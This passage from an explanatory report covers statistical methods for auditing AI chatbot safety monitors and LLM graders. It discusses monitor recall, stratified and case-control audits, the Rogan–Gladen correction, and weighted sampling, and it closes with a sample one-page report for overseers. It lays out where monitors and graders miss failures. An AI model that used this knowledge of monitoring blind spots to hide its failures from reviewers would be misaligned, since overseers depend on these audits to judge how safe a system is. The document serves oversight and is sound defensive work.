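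From the same figures, she can make a first estimate of the monitor's recall. It caught 120 of an estimated 180 failures, or 67%, while its true recall is 60%. But the limits on her estimate allow any recall from about 10% to 85%.

A stratified audit can give a looser upper limit on unseen failures than a simple random audit. A simple random audit of 5,000 unflagged conversations would most likely find no failures, which would put the number of unseen failures at no more than about 600. With the same amount of reading, the stratified audit gives a limit of about 1,110. It is better at finding where the failures are, but it gives the overseer a tighter upper limit only if enough of the reading goes to conversations that look harmless.

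Farahat (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Who Is the Regression About?*, which used a language model to label which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings were remote. The model wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, so a check of the flagged postings would have found it very precise. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs it caught. Farahat discovered this by having readers check both flagged and unflagged postings. The largest unflagged group again contributed most of the uncertainty, with one checked posting sometimes representing 300.

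In the audit, a person's judgement of whether a job was remote varied with pay about three times as steeply when they could see the salary as when it was hidden, although the evidence for this difference wasn't conclusive. As a precaution, a safety lead could hide the monitor's scores from the people reading the sample.

### A weighted audit in daily use

Every day, Pinterest samples its images and videos to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a particular rule. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and how risky an automated model rates it, but every item has at least a small chance. A language model labels the selected items, and the calculation divides each item's contribution by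 its chance of selection, so oversampling risky items doesn't inflate the estimate.

For three types of rule-breaking content, sampling with the risk scores found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each type and can detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5%. The estimated rates were only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, which matters for overseers who rely on complaints.

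Favouring risky cases too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying views by the risk score when sampling narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Multiplying by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because low-risk items were sampled so rarely that any violation among them carried a very large weight. Poorer risk scores also widened the interval but did not bias the estimate.

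*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports similar trouble with language models. The method makes a model's failures more common so that testers can study them, then estimates how often the original model fails. With the same number of labels, direct sampling found no failures for most of the models and failures tested. But some weighted estimates were far too high because a single rare failure happened to appear and determined the result.

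Sampling by judgement is harder to correct. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend choosing more transcripts from small but critical categories, such as mental health crises, when researchers first explore their records. They also warn that exploration alone isn't rigorous evidence. A reviewer who opens whichever transcripts look interesting doesn't know each one's chance of being selected, so nobody can weight her findings.

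### Case-control samples

When the safety lead wants to know what makes failures more likely and does not yet need a rate, she can use a *case-control sample*, which compares the known failures with randomly chosen ordinary conversations. The managers at the Challenger meeting left out this kind of comparison when they looked only at flights with damaged seals.

She takes the 120 confirmed failures and 480 random conversations, and records how many are long.

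| | Long | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| Ordinary conversations | 96 | 384 | 480 |

The odds that a failure is long are 84 to 36, and the odds that an ordinary conversation is long are 96 to 384. Dividing one by the other gives the *odds ratio*:

(84 ÷ 36) ÷ (96 ÷ 384) = 9.3

When failures are rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so the known failures are about nine times as common in long conversations as in short ones. The 95% interval is roughly 6 to 15. She needed to read only 480 new conversations, which cost about $1,600. Reading twice as many would barely narrow the interval, because the number of failures, 120, now limits its precision.

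The sample does not show the absolute failure rate. Failures make up 20% of it only because she chose four ordinary conversations for each failure. If she had chosen 1,080 ordinary conversations, failures would make up 10%.

Her choice of ordinary conversations also affects the odds ratio. The monitor's 1,000 false alarms are not a representative sample, although they would be convenient because reviewers have already read them. If the monitor tends to flag long conversations and 60% of the false alarms are long, the odds ratio falls to about 1.6, and she might dismiss conversation length as unimportant. Random selection avoids this problem, but the result can still mislead her if the monitor catches failures more easily in long conversations.

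Mohl and colleagues used a design that is close to a case-control sample but can also yield rates. For each benchmark, they aimed to review 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not. Because they knew how many transcripts were in each group, they could weight the results to represent the whole collection. Recording those totals takes almost no effort, and without them the safety lead would have to start again if her minister later asked for a rate.

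### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Paying people to read is the main cost of all these audits, so companies increasingly use AI graders instead. At Pinterest, labels from a language model cost about 95% less than labels from people. But a grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the failures it is supposed to count.

The standard correction uses the grader's *sensitivity*, which here is another word for recall, and its *specificity*, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways a case can receive a positive label:

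observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI graders.

Take a grader that marks 0.15% of conversations as failures, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among 100,000 conversations it marks 150, of which about 100 are false alarms. The other 50 are 80% of the real failures, so there are about 63 failures, a true rate of 0.063%. The answer depends heavily on the specificity:

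| Specificity | False alarms per 100,000 | Corrected true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | About 50 | 0.125% |
| 99.9% | About 100 | 0.063% |
| 99.85% | About 150 | 0 |
| 99.8% | About 200 | Below zero |

If the specificity is 99.85% instead of 99.9%, the estimated failure rate falls to zero. The calculation can also give a negative rate, which is impossible and usually means that the specificity is wrong or that chance has affected one of the figures.

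Measuring specificity this accurately takes a lot of work. If a grader raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless conversations, the rule of three implies only that its specificity is above 99.9%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 harmless conversations that people have already checked.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with an easier problem, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether two comments on a scientific paper made similar points. On pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. The study's confidence interval allowed for chance in both figures and for differences between papers. That is good practice, but a test set of this size would be far too small for the chatbot. Even a single false alarm in 94 pairs would be a rate of 1.1%, about 50 times the chatbot's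 failure rate.

A grader's error rates can also change with the model it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The same AI judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on another's. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about 11 times as large. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models made the more accurate model appear worse, with high statistical confidence. A developer therefore shouldn't correct this year's figures with error rates measured on last year's chatbot.

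The formula also cannot correct the results of a grader that finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. With an observed failure rate of zero, the corrected rate is zero or less, whatever the check's sensitivity. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the check recorded a suspected fault in 125, but the check never used those notes because it failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

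For rare failures, the most practical remedy is to have people read every case the grader marks as a failure. The same grader will mark about 116 of 100,000 chatbot conversations, and 16 of those will be real failures. Reading all 116 costs under 400 dollars and removes the false alarms, provided the readers judge them correctly. Dividing 16 by the grader's 80% recall gives 20 failures, or 1 in 5,000 conversations. The recall itself must still be estimated, and a small sample of conversations that the grader passed would estimate it only roughly.

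Another approach corrects the grader's overall failure rate without using its error rates. People label a random sample of the conversations the grader has read. The safety lead subtracts the grader's labels from theirs and adds the average difference to the grader's overall rate. If the grader marks 0.15% of all conversations as failures, and people find 12 failures in a random sample of 20,000 where the grader marked 30, the difference is −0.09 percentage points and the corrected rate is 0.06%. Farahat used this method because it remains valid when the grader makes more mistakes on some kinds of case than on others. It still requires thousands of human labels.

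According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest designs its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, and corrects the measured rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of it. The company treats a sudden rise in violations as suspect until people have checked the items that contribute most to the rise.

### Combining flagged and ordinary review

Reviewers also have to spend time fixing failures, and the best sample for that is not the best one for estimating a rate. Chohlas-Wood's simulation concerns SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of spending. States can have staff check cases before payment, but can't afford to check them all.

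He compared three ways to choose what to check, using real audit records and invented AI flags. The first used AI flags that point to a specific problem, such as wages that don't match a payslip. The second used a statistical model to rank cases by risk, and staff searched the risky ones. The third combined the two, checking the flags first and then searching risky cases that had none.

| Method | States brought below 6%, of 27 |
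|---|---|
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Risk scores alone | 25 |
| Both combined | 26 |

Of the 27, only Washington, D.C., stayed above the threshold under the combined method. Flags alone did worst because they can't reveal income that an applicant never mentioned. Where risk scores alone also reached the target, they typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. These savings depend on assumptions that favour flags. The simulation assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. Nobody has yet shown that an AI system can flag SNAP errors this well.

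The official error rate comes only from a separate random sample that each state draws every month. Auditors examine those cases in depth and interview the households again. A state that improves its flags will find more errors, but its official rate should still fall if it makes fewer wrong payments.

An AI company could divide its reviewers' time in the same way, giving most of it to the flagged queue and a fixed share to a random audit, which managers could not cut when the queue gets long. For the audits of AI research mentioned earlier, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also allows selection by risk, at random or both, but its 99% figure applies only to random selection.

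### A one-page report for an overseer

The safety lead can use the results of the stratified audit to replace her 120 transcripts with a page like this one. The dates and exclusions are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Frame | All conversations with the current chatbot, January to March. Excludes temporary chats and business accounts, about 8% of use |
| Exposure | 1,000,000 conversations |
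| Flagged | 1,120 |
| Reviewed | All 1,120 flagged, plus random samples of 2,000 out of 20,000 with middle scores and 3,000 out of 978,880 with low scores |
| Confirmed | 120 failures among the flagged conversations |
| Audit result | 6 failures among middle scores, which scales to 60, and none among low scores. Estimated total: 180, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Interval | 142 to 1,230 failures, or 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 800, with at least 90% confidence |

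The page should also define a failure and report how well reviewers did on cases with known answers. The interval is calculated as if reviewers missed no failures. If they caught only 80% of the failures they read, the limit for low-score conversations would rise from 979 to about 1,220.

The interval matters most when the audit finds no failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a published failure rate of 0%, without a denominator or a rounding rule, may not even mean zero failures. Even with a denominator, readers need to know how the testers chose the cases and what they counted. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a system for evaluating AI, reports a zero better. It found no false detections among 20 components, gave an upper limit of 13.9% for the false detection rate, and restricted the claim to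 the kinds of component it had sampled.

A regulator who received the safety lead's page could tell her minister that the chatbot fails in at least 1 in 7,000 of the conversations covered, and probably in no more than 1 in 800. If that range is too wide for the decision, she could also ask for another 27,000 low-score conversations to be read. That would cost about 90,000 dollars and, if all of them were harmless, would lower the upper limit from 1,230 failures to about 350.
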